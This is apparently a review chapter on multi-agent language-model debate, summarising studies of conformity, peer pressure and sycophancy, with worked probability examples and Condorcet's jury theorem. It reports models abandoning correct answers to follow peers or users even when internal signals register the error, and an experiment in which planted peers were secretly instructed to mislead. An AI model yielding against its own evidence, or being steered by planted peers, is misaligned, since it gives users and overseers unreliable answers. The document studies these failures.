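These counts understate how well the copies used a correct answer when one was available. Nearly half of the stable wrong answers came from copies with no correct peer, and only 11 per cent came from copies whose peers were mostly correct. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at wrong copies with at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared a copy's first answer. On that basis, wrong copies moved to the right answer about 33 per cent of the time and right copies moved to a wrong one about 24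 per cent of the time, so peers' answers moved copies somewhat more towards the truth than away from it.

The group gained nothing from this.

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
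| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate reached the same majority accuracy as self-reflection but used 57 per cent more tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. On 107 questions the majority was right after debate but wrong after self-reflection, and on another 107 the reverse was true. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote. If three of five copies are right and a fourth joins them, individual accuracy goes from 60 to 80 per cent, but the majority was already right.

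The self-reflection control is not perfectly neutral. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider, perhaps because the second wording may suggest that the first answer was wrong. The rate of change also varies widely between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers on reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. Both of these newer models made almost as many harmful adoptions as beneficial ones, with 40 beneficial and 39 harmful for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 39 and 37 for Qwen3-Plus.

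### One right answer among five

Hao and colleagues tested how much the number of correct peers matters. They chose 250 questions on which a copy of GPT-4o had given a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. They then showed the copy answers from four invented peers, without reasons.

| Correct peers out of four | Copies that ended up right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
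| 3 | 89.2% |

When no peer was correct, three of the invented peers gave the same wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong answer. Replacing the fourth peer's answer with the right one raised accuracy by only 8.4 points, while a second correct peer added 47.2 points. If the copies could usually recognise the right answer when they saw it, one correct peer would have been enough. They seem to have responded mainly to how many peers supported each answer.

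This leaves a lone correct copy with little chance of winning over its group. Suppose one of five copies is right and the other four share a wrong answer. Each of the four sees one correct peer and three who share its wrong answer. In the ordinary debates, stable copies in this position adopted the right answer 18.9 per cent of the time after seeing the answers, and 14.8 per cent after also reading the reasoning. These figures are close to the 14 per cent in the planted test. The correct copy needs two of the four to switch for a majority. If each has a 15 per cent chance of switching, the chance that at least two do is about 11 per cent.

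A copy that alone has the right answer must also keep it. Hao and colleagues recorded 98 cases in which a copy had a correct answer that no peer shared, and that remained stable on reconsideration. The copy switched to a wrong answer in 68 per cent of these cases after seeing its peers' answers, and in 96 per cent after also reading their reasoning. At these rates, the right answer would win the vote about 4 per cent of the time if the copies saw only answers, and less than 2 per cent of the time if they also read the reasoning. These estimates are rough because they assume that the copies change their answers independently.

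Here, reasoning seems to have helped the majority rather than the outnumbered copy, even though a good argument is all an outnumbered copy has. Another experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests one reason. They told a model that its earlier answer was the correct one, then showed it a single peer with a wrong answer. The peer gave the wrong answer by itself or with one of three additions: a claim that it was correct, vague text with no information about the question, or a plausible but mistaken argument. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

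| Model | Answer alone | Claim that it is correct | Vague text | Plausible wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 64.8% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when a plausible argument came with it. Vague text also made GPT-4o more likely to switch, but it made DeepSeek less likely to. Some of the longer passages' effect may have come from their length alone. The rates of switching are much higher than in ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.

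The models changed their answers much less often on questions they found easy. One test used about 14,000 correct answers, many of them to questions that had caused no disagreement. In each case, three invented peers supported a wrong answer and one supported the right one. GPT-4o kept its correct answer 95 per cent of the time and Qwen3-Plus 97 per cent. As with moral dilemmas, peers had the most influence when the model was already unsure.

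### Groups of unequal models

Hao's main debates used copies of one model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) also mixed models of different ability in groups of three, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, debated for two rounds and voted. The researchers repeated this five times.

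On common-sense questions, all ten combinations of models scored lower after debate than a vote on their first answers did, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, seven did worse and three did better. The largest loss was 12 points, for one Llama and two copies of Mistral. On school mathematics problems, six did better and four did worse. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini hardly changed on any of the tests. The standard errors were around 2 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

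Among the answers that changed, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This seems to conflict with Hao's results, but the two studies started from very different levels of accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for the effect. Let p be the share of participants who are right, a the chance that a wrong one becomes right in a round, and b the chance that a right one becomes wrong. Then

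change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

This is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). Suppose a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent, so the threshold is 67 per cent. A group that starts at 50 per cent accuracy rises to 55 per cent, but one that starts at 80 per cent falls to 76 per cent. In the second group, harmful changes outnumber beneficial ones even though wrong participants are twice as likely to change their answers, because four times as many participants start out right as wrong.

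Hao's copies started at 37 per cent because the researchers followed only disputed questions. In Wynn's tests, GPT-4o-mini alone was right on about 75 to 93 per cent of the questions. The formula treats a and b as fixed, but Hao's planted answers show that they depend heavily on how many peers agree. The formula still explains why a raw count of harmful changes can't show whether models follow good answers less readily than bad ones.

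Wynn and colleagues also found that models with the correct answer were most likely to switch to a wrong one when no other model agreed with them. Telling the models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not make these switches less common.

### More agreement without more accuracy

If debate mainly makes models conform to one another, agreement should rise even when accuracy does not. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this by having ten copies of the same model debate over three rounds. They used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of hard questions, one of arithmetic problems with awkward numbers and one from subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

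They tested debate and self-correction, in which a copy revised its answer without seeing a peer's response. As an unusual control, they also had copies revise their answers after reading their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Changes in this control condition could not have come from what peers wrote about the question.

| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
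|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Other subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Other subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

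Debate did worse than self-correction in all six rows, though the two differences for Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as many tokens. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic more than doubled with debate, but it rose slightly more when Qwen's copies read about the wrong problems. Someone who saw only the first two columns would have credited debate with the gain.

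Agreement, by contrast, was higher after debate for Qwen and Llama. On the arithmetic problems, an average of 84 per cent of the Qwen copies shared the most popular answer after debate, compared with 73 per cent after self-correction. For Llama the figures were 68 and 47 per cent. Both models also agreed more after debate in the other subjects, with no gain in accuracy. Ministral's copies agreed less on arithmetic after debate than after self-correction, and they abandoned a correct answer 70 per cent of the time after reading their peers' responses.

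The design may have put debate at a disadvantage. The copies saw only shortened versions of their peers' reasoning, limited to about 140 tokens, so they may have missed the step that mattered. Five of the six rows are also based on only 100 questions each.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate between five copies of the model reached 56.7 per cent accuracy, and voting on independent answers with a comparable amount of computation reached 58.1 per cent. That difference is well within the margin of error. But after debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent when they answered independently.

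Debate presumably also produced more unanimous right answers, so these two figures alone don't show how far to trust a unanimous group. Calibration error, the average gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, is a better guide. It was 0.271 after debate and 0.079 for independent answers. A unanimous answer is therefore much less reliable after debate than when the models answered independently.

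In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to sycophancy between models. They tested pairs and trios of Qwen3-32B (2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024), using copies of one model in some groups and mixing the two in others. When the models first disagreed but at least one was right, the researchers counted a "disagreement collapse" if the debate didn't end with every model on the right answer. In debates without a judge, collapses occurred in 55 to 86 per cent of these cases for pairs and 27 to 52 per cent for trios.

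The measure of "collapse" also counts debates in which a participant defended the right answer to the end but didn't convince the others, so the word is too strong for some of these cases. To connect the failures with sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how much each participant echoed its peers without reasoning of its own. Participants with higher ratings also abandoned correct positions more often (correlation 0.90). But GPT-5-mini could see whether a participant had switched to a peer's answer, and its instructions counted switching to match others without independent reasoning as sycophantic. The two measures overlap, so the correlation doesn't show that a tendency to agree caused the errors.

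In a more direct test, researchers instructed pairs of Qwen copies to be more or less agreeable as they debated common-sense questions. The pairs' accuracy ranged from 82.0 to 83.9 per cent and was lowest when both copies were told to keep the peace. Making the copies less agreeable helped a little, but even the best setting was less accurate than Qwen alone, which scored 85.5 per cent.

### Where debate does better

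Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) report the most favourable results, in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They recorded 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each between three copies of one model. They counted a collapse when a correct majority became a wrong one, and a correction when a wrong majority became right. There were 253 collapses in all, 251 of them in the 6,525 debates between models that the researchers ran themselves. Those 6,525 debates also produced 804 corrections, so debate raised the accuracy of the vote in them by about 8.5 percentage points.

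These totals combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but debate overturned 2 per cent of Claude's correct majorities and 8 per cent of Llama's. It overturned nearly half of the correct majorities for one version of Qwen. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had one collapse each in 200 debates. How often models change their answers therefore doesn't show whether they are moving towards the correct one. This limits what we can learn from debates on moral questions when we can only count how often models change their verdicts.

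Part of the 8.5-point gain may come from how the researchers scored ties. When three copies gave three different answers, the researchers used the alphabetically first option as the starting answer. If that option was wrong and the copies later agreed on the right one, they counted the change as a correction, even though there had been no wrong majority to correct.

A follow-up experiment addressed this by scoring ties as undecided, and added a control in which each copy received the debate prompt with only its own previous answer. Across 12 repeated settings, this private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate when a tie counted as wrong. When Li and colleagues instead gave each tie the credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn on average, debate ranged from 1.6 points more accurate than private revision to 0.4 points less accurate. Much of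 debate's advantage therefore came from producing a decision when the copies would otherwise have remained split.

However, the follow-up also included eleven tests of open-weight models, mostly from 2025, that reason at length before answering. Debate produced more correct answers than private revision in all eleven, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, went from 87.2 to 92.6 per cent on hard mathematics problems after debate, and private revision got 50 fewer of the 1,324 problems right than debate did. Debate also beat the copies' first vote in ten of the eleven tests and equalled it in the other. It required more computation than private revision, since copies that read one another's answers process more text. Ties counted as undecided here too.

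Some of Wynn's mixed groups also gained from debate. The group with one copy of each model improved by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on mathematics, and GPT-4o-mini with two copies of Llama improved by 3.0 and 4.4 points. In both groups, the strongest model had only one vote of three, so the others often outvoted it in the first vote when it was right. Debate gave it a chance to change their answers. But on MMLU the group with one copy of each model reached only 63.4 per cent after debate, well below the 82.6 per cent that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

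Reasoning puzzles seem to suit debate better than general knowledge does. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three models a puzzle about choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Average scores rose after discussion in every combination of models they tried. Groups of three Qwen3-14B copies went from 0.73 to 0.85 out of 1, and on average ended above their best member's first score. Groups of people who had discussed the same kind of puzzle in a text chat rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

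Here too, when exactly one of the three models started with the right answer, the group often ended with a lower average score than that member, in 46 to 51 per cent of runs. Human groups did so more often, in 53 to 79 per cent of cases, although there were fewer than a hundred such groups. Tak and colleagues measured these changes against the members' first answers, so some of the models' gains may come from having longer to think.

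Debate should help most when participants know different things, because voting separately cannot combine their knowledge. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose one of four candidates. All the copies saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six other facts, and those six together favoured the right candidate.

Debate chose the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a vote that used about as many tokens. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and a single copy with all the facts scored 92.5 per cent. Copies that read messages about other cases chose correctly 24.8 per cent of the time, more often than copies that read relevant messages, though they also used more tokens. Debate probably beat the vote largely because it disrupted a mistake the copies shared. All five copies mentioned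 both of their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. The groups that Wan and colleagues studied similarly lost relevant facts while discussing moral disputes.

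## Is giving way to peers sycophancy or a reasonable use of evidence?

A model that drops a correct answer because its peers disagree has made a mistake, but the change may still have been reasonable. If the model had low confidence in its answer and could not detect that its peers were wrong, following them may have been its best option. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why models give way.

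One explanation for why models give way to peers is that they have learned to seek approval. Developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people reward agreement, a model learns to agree with users and may treat peers the same way, as Du and colleagues suspected in 2023. The other explanation is that an uncertain model uses its peers' answers as evidence, much as someone unsure of a date might ask a friend.

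### What each account predicts

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model assigns its own a 60 per cent probability of being right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A peer that is right 70 per cent of the time, or odds of about 2.33 to 1, gives the other answer. Dividing the model's odds by the peer's gives 0.64, a probability of 39 per cent, so the model should switch. A model that started at 95 per cent should fall to 89 per cent and keep its answer. If the peer is right only half the time, neither model should change its confidence.

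| | If models seek approval | If models use evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | They give way even when sure | They give way mainly when unsure |
| Reliability of peers | It matters little | It matters a great deal |
| Group labels | They follow those they want to please | Labels matter only if they indicate accuracy |
| Secret answers | They return to their own view | They keep the new answer |

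The same model could give way to its peers both to win approval and because it treats their views as evidence. The approval explanation doesn't settle whether models will defer more to people or to other models. If the habit comes from pleasing human raters, they should defer more to people, but a general tendency to fit in could make them defer more to other models.

### Sure and unsure models

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested the prediction about confidence with seven models and a simulated user. They first asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times and six open-weight models 100 times. They then calculated the entropy of each model's answers, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Next, the model answered a four-option version of the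 question, and the user suggested a new option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to it, averaged across all seven.

| Questions | Same answer every time (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Some models switched answers much more often when they were uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7 per cent of the economics questions it answered consistently and 77 per cent of those it answered inconsistently. Olmo 3.1 32B, however, switched on about 5 per cent of the business questions whether or not it answered them consistently.

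Guo and colleagues call switching by a consistent model "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training. That goes beyond what they tested. In their main experiment, the user only asked the model to consider another option and didn't endorse it, so the model had no user opinion to agree with. It could have taken the request as a hint that its first answer was wrong, and a model can be wrong even if it answers consistently. Models generally switched more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, but sycophancy and reasonable use of evidence would both produce this result, since experts have authority and also tend to be right.

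*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) compared nine models with an exact standard by telling them how reliable each piece of information was. The models acted as clinicians, lawyers or investment analysts. A clinician, for example, had to choose between two diagnoses, knowing one symptom and the opinions of one to three colleagues. The symptom and each colleague's opinion were each right two times in three. A perfect reasoner would give every piece of information a weight of 1.

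| Scenario | Reliability of each piece | Weight on own information | Weight on advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

The models gave their advisers too much weight only in the legal scenario, where all the information was barely more reliable than a coin toss. The study interprets this as a shift towards normative influence under high uncertainty. But the error is small. A weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time as if they were right about 58 per cent of the time. Only the legal scenario had such unreliable information, so its subject matter, rather than the uncertainty, could be the cause. In the other two scenarios, models moved less than the advisers' opinions justified, which is hard to explain as a wish to please them.

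### When the evidence is plain

Uncertainty is a poor explanation for conformity when a model can answer correctly on its own. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) adapted classic visual experiments from social psychology for models that can read images. The models were nearly perfect when they answered alone but became highly susceptible to group influence. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that follow-up research of this kind suggests following the majority can lead models to wrong answers, though it also helps them coordinate.

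A model that reads the picture correctly almost every time has little to learn from its peers. Their disagreement is some evidence against its answer, but they may share a fault, such as a corrupted copy of the picture. Suppose the model's odds of being right are 999 to 1, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that a shared fault would lead all its peers to the same wrong answer. Their agreement can then multiply the odds of that answer by at most 50, however many peers there are. The model's odds of being right are still at least about 20 to 1, so it should keep its answer. It should give way only if it thinks the chance of such a fault is below 1 in 999.

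The visual test doesn't entirely rule out uncertainty, because a model can be accurate without being confident. The group's effect depended on the task's difficulty, as we would expect if models treat their peers' answers as evidence. It also depended on the group's size, its unanimity and the characteristics of the source.

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) measured confidence directly, selecting 400 humanities questions on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer a probability above 80 per cent. In the paper's example, the model first answers correctly that Kant considered only a good will to be good without qualification, but switches to "right action" after its peers argue for that. When three named models argued for a wrong answer, followed by a closing line stating that they all agreed, Llama gave way on 76 per cent of the questions.

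That figure alone doesn't refute the evidence account. If a question has two options and a model is 80 per cent sure of the right one, its odds are 4 to 1. Three independent peers that are each right 70 per cent of the time would outweigh that confidence if they all disagreed with the model, but not if one of them supported the right answer. Llama behaved much like this, in that its rate of giving way fell from 76 to 5 per cent when one peer argued for the right answer.

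When Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the three arguments without names or a closing line, Llama gave way on 36 per cent of the questions. Adding a closing line stating that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81 per cent. This increase is harder to explain as a reasonable use of evidence, because Llama had already been given all three arguments, so the line added nothing new.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model read the opinions of five peers before making a decision. Some peers had secret instructions to defend a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

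One set of questions tested social stereotypes, some with a text that settled the answer and some with a text that didn't. When the text didn't settle the answer, models resisted one or two misleading peers but quickly followed a majority. When it did, accuracy began to fall with the first misleading peer but declined less steeply after that. Clear evidence protected the models only partly. However, the models were instructed to integrate their peers' opinions, so some of their conformity may have been obedience to that instruction.

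Ko and colleagues also found that a single peer arguing for a wrong answer was more misleading when its argument was longer, and that larger, more capable models misled others more than smaller ones did. Deferring to a capable peer is often sensible, and a longer argument may contain more reasons, but here the peers were defending wrong answers and the model reading their arguments often failed to notice.

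The newest models seem to resist answers that are plainly wrong. In the missing-word test by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, models such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the group when its word was far in meaning from their own. For words the models already used some of the time, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one participant and stopped growing at about five participants. A reasoner who worried that its peers shared the same faults would show a similar plateau, because a tenth peer does little to rule those faults out. The models still differed widely, with a shift of 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash when there were ten participants.

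### Which peers models follow

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with private reconsideration in three open-weight models, using 2,400 questions, 800 of them on values and moral judgement. In all three models, a peer's stated track record affected the model's preferences more than the peer's professional status did. This is good evidence that giving way is a reasonable use of evidence, because a track record is a more direct measure of how often a peer is right.

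Other experiments show that models respond to information with no bearing on accuracy. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it and its peers belonged to.

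| How the groups differed | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" or "green", with no further meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Models followed a majority of their own colour about four times as often as one of the other colour, although colour was no evidence of accuracy. The effect was smaller than in people. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which 58 per cent of people's answers conformed to their own group and 8 per cent to another. A model has no grounds for treating its own colour as the accurate one, even if it could reasonably infer that experimenters mention colours for a reason.

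The results don't fit a simple version of the approval account either. If models had learned to defer to people and merely extended the habit to peers, a human majority should have influenced them more than an AI majority, but it influenced them less. However, the models resisted human majorities less than majorities from the GPT family, and Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may explain this.

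They also added an ally that gave the correct answer. Models followed their own group's wrong majority 21.4 per cent of the time when the ally belonged to the other group, compared with 16.7 per cent without an ally. An ally from the model's own group hardly changed its response to that majority, whereas one correct peer greatly helped Llama in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment. The experiments used different models, questions and numbers of peers, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

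Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the group effect. Conformity fell to 6.7 per cent without labels, and to averages of 8.1 per cent with peers from the model's own group and 5.6 per cent with peers from the other group. Neither average was clearly different from the rate without labels, though the colours still had a small effect. This suggests that models use group labels as a shortcut mainly when they answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning does not always reduce conformity, however, since Ko and colleagues found that a reasoning model was about as susceptible to misleading peers as the other models.

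Social standing can also matter. Burton, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that agents given a lower status were easier to persuade than those given a higher one. In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, four of six models followed a speaker more often after reading that others had supported that speaker in earlier, unrelated discussions. When a stranger wore a shirt of the same colour as that speaker's, three models followed the stranger more often and one less often, while the other two never followed the stranger, whatever the shirt colour.

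A model sometimes gives way to peers who offer no reasons and are in the minority. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models yes-or-no questions about values, attitudes and other commitments. The prompt included the model's previous answer and the percentage of peers who disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when fewer than half did.

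If peers' votes were evidence, the majority on GPT-4o mini's side should have made it more confident. But the software had assigned its position, so it may have leaned toward the other answer from the start. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that moving a model from yes to no could take more or less pressure than moving it from no to yes, so the number of disagreeing peers is not enough to predict when a model will change its answer.

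### Public and private answers

If models give way to peers out of sycophancy, they should conform less when their votes are secret, and most of the models in the fruit vote did. In another version, Bito and colleagues told the models that their peers had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, and five of the six models conformed more. Several models therefore responded both to an audience and to better-informed peers, so neither sycophancy nor reasonable use of evidence alone explains their behaviour.

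The private ratings that Keshmirian and colleagues collected after moral discussions don't show whether giving way to peers is sycophancy or a reasonable use of evidence, because the models could still read what they had said.

Bito and colleagues looked for the same distinction inside Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how its internal activity changed when the ballot became public and when peers became better informed. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers and became similar only near the output. This is consistent with two separate processes. But the prompts also contained different sentences, one about names and one about the room, and a model would process those differently even if it conformed for the same reason in both cases.

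### What training changes

Researchers can test whether RLHF causes conformity by comparing a chat model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Kumarappan and Mujoo did this for the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, presenting the peers' arguments in three ways. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model gave way at least as often as the chat model. When the prompt presented the peers' arguments as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen gave way 92 per cent of the time before chat training and 38 per cent after it.

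RLHF therefore can't be the original source of this behaviour in these models. But a base model that gives way may only be predicting how the text continues, rather than weighing evidence about the question. The prompt ended with the start of a sentence announcing the correct answer, and a text in which three sources agree on an answer will usually go on to give that answer. This third explanation involves neither a wish for approval nor a judgement about the peers' reliability.

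Later training can still make agreement more or less common. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) measured how often models agreed with a user's false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base model but different later training, and the rate fell from 39 per cent in the first to 3.5 per cent in the second. Training on preferred answers had the opposite effect on Zephyr 7B, which agreed 3.6 times as often as Mistral 7B.

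### What happens inside a model that agrees

Pandey also examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In twelve open-weight models, many of the heads most involved in judging a statement false were also among the most involved when a user made a false claim. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which was 70 per cent compared with 69. The heads seem to make the model less likely to agree with a user's error.

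Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. Further training to reduce sycophancy cut agreement from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma, but a detector for the error signal worked about as well as before.

This rules out simple ignorance as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models were being sycophantic. A person can privately think a date is wrong and still accept it from a historian. The signal is also a measurable pattern in the network, which may not amount to knowledge in the ordinary sense.

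A misleading group may affect a model differently from a mistaken user. Kumarappan and Mujoo applied a detector trained to read the correct answer from Llama's internal activity. Under peer pressure, the detector found that answer in only 19 per cent of cases, below the 25 per cent expected by chance. Replacing the activity in a middle layer with activity from a run without peers restored about 96 per cent of the probability that the right answer had lost. They conclude that peer pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning about the question rather than switching on a separate mechanism for agreeing.

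In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, this early answer already matched its eventual one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The other two models showed the same pattern. This result fits both sycophancy and a reasonable use of evidence, because a good argument could change a model's mind as it reads. But the reasons a model writes afterwards often can't be what changed its answer.

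### When results cannot check a model's confidence

When Pandey tested agreement with contested claims that have no factual answer, many of the same heads were active as for agreement with factual errors, but they produced an almost unrelated pattern. Switching off the heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement. A detector for factual errors would therefore probably miss cases where a model accepts a moral verdict against its own judgement.

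How consistently a model answers is also hard to interpret on moral questions. If a model gives one answer to an exam question in 60 per cent of runs, researchers can check how often such answers are right, but they have no answer key when it clears someone of blame in 60 per cent of runs. Its verdict may vary because it has missed something a peer could point out, or because both verdicts are defensible and there is nothing to correct.

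Whether the model should switch also depends on how reliable its peers are. If it is 60 per cent confident in its answer, it should follow a dissenting peer that is right 70 per cent of the time, but not one that is right 55 per cent of the time. Nobody can measure how often a peer's moral verdicts are right, so the model lacks the most useful guide to a peer's reliability, a track record. The size of the majority, the length of an argument and a group label can still influence the model.

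This also makes the problem difficult to fix through training. Guo and colleagues suggest that a medical assistant should yield more readily to a physician than to a patient, because the physician usually knows more. Developers can test such a policy by counting correct diagnoses. When a model debates moral questions, they can count how often it gives way, but they have no accuracy score for judging whether that is too often or not often enough.

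## When would agreement after discussion be evidence of the right answer?

Agreement is evidence for an answer when the group is more likely to agree on it if it is right than if it is wrong. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which agreement should multiply the odds that the answer is right. If the group would have settled on the same answer either way, the ratio is 1 and its agreement is no evidence. This test assumes that moral questions have right answers, which philosophers dispute.

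### Five judges and one answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and five judges are each right 60 per cent of the time. One judge's vote for an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the judges decide independently, their majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, and a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If four of them copy the first, all five always agree, but their unanimity multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because the four copied votes add no information.

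Judges may also copy only some of the time. In the middle row of the table, each of the other four judges copies the first judge half the time and otherwise decides alone.

| How the other four decide | Unanimity multiplies the odds by | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7.6 | 88% |
| Copying half of the time | 2.6 | 72% |
| Always copying | 1.5 | 60% |

Independent judges this accurate would all agree only about 9 per cent of the time. If a group agrees much more often than its members' accuracy implies, its members are probably not judging independently.

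The same arithmetic applies to a debate. If five such models split 3 to 2 in their first answers, the two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's, and the split multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. If the dissenters then join the majority, but would have joined any majority, the factor is still 1.5. It rises only if they were more likely to join a majority that was right than one that was wrong.

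### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100 per cent accuracy. The question must have two possible answers, and each judge must be right more than half of the time. The judges' votes must also be independent once the right answer is fixed, so that one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is mistaken. If each judge is right less than half of the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

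| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If five independent judges are each right 40 per cent of the time and they all agree, the odds that their answer is right should fall by a factor of 7.6. Agreement among independent judges is therefore trustworthy only if there is also some reason to think they are better than chance. In one test by Choi and colleagues, which comes close to a value judgement, copies of Qwen2.5-7B chose which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, and the answer key recorded people's preferences. One copy matched the key 47.7 per cent of the time, which is near chance, so voting could add little, and a vote among five copies matched it 48.7 per cent of the time.

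Choi and colleagues prove that the most common answer in a large group of independent judges will almost certainly be right, as long as each judge is more likely to choose the right answer than any other. With more than two options, the right answer therefore doesn't need majority support. For example, a judge who is right 40 per cent of the time and chooses each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time meets this condition.

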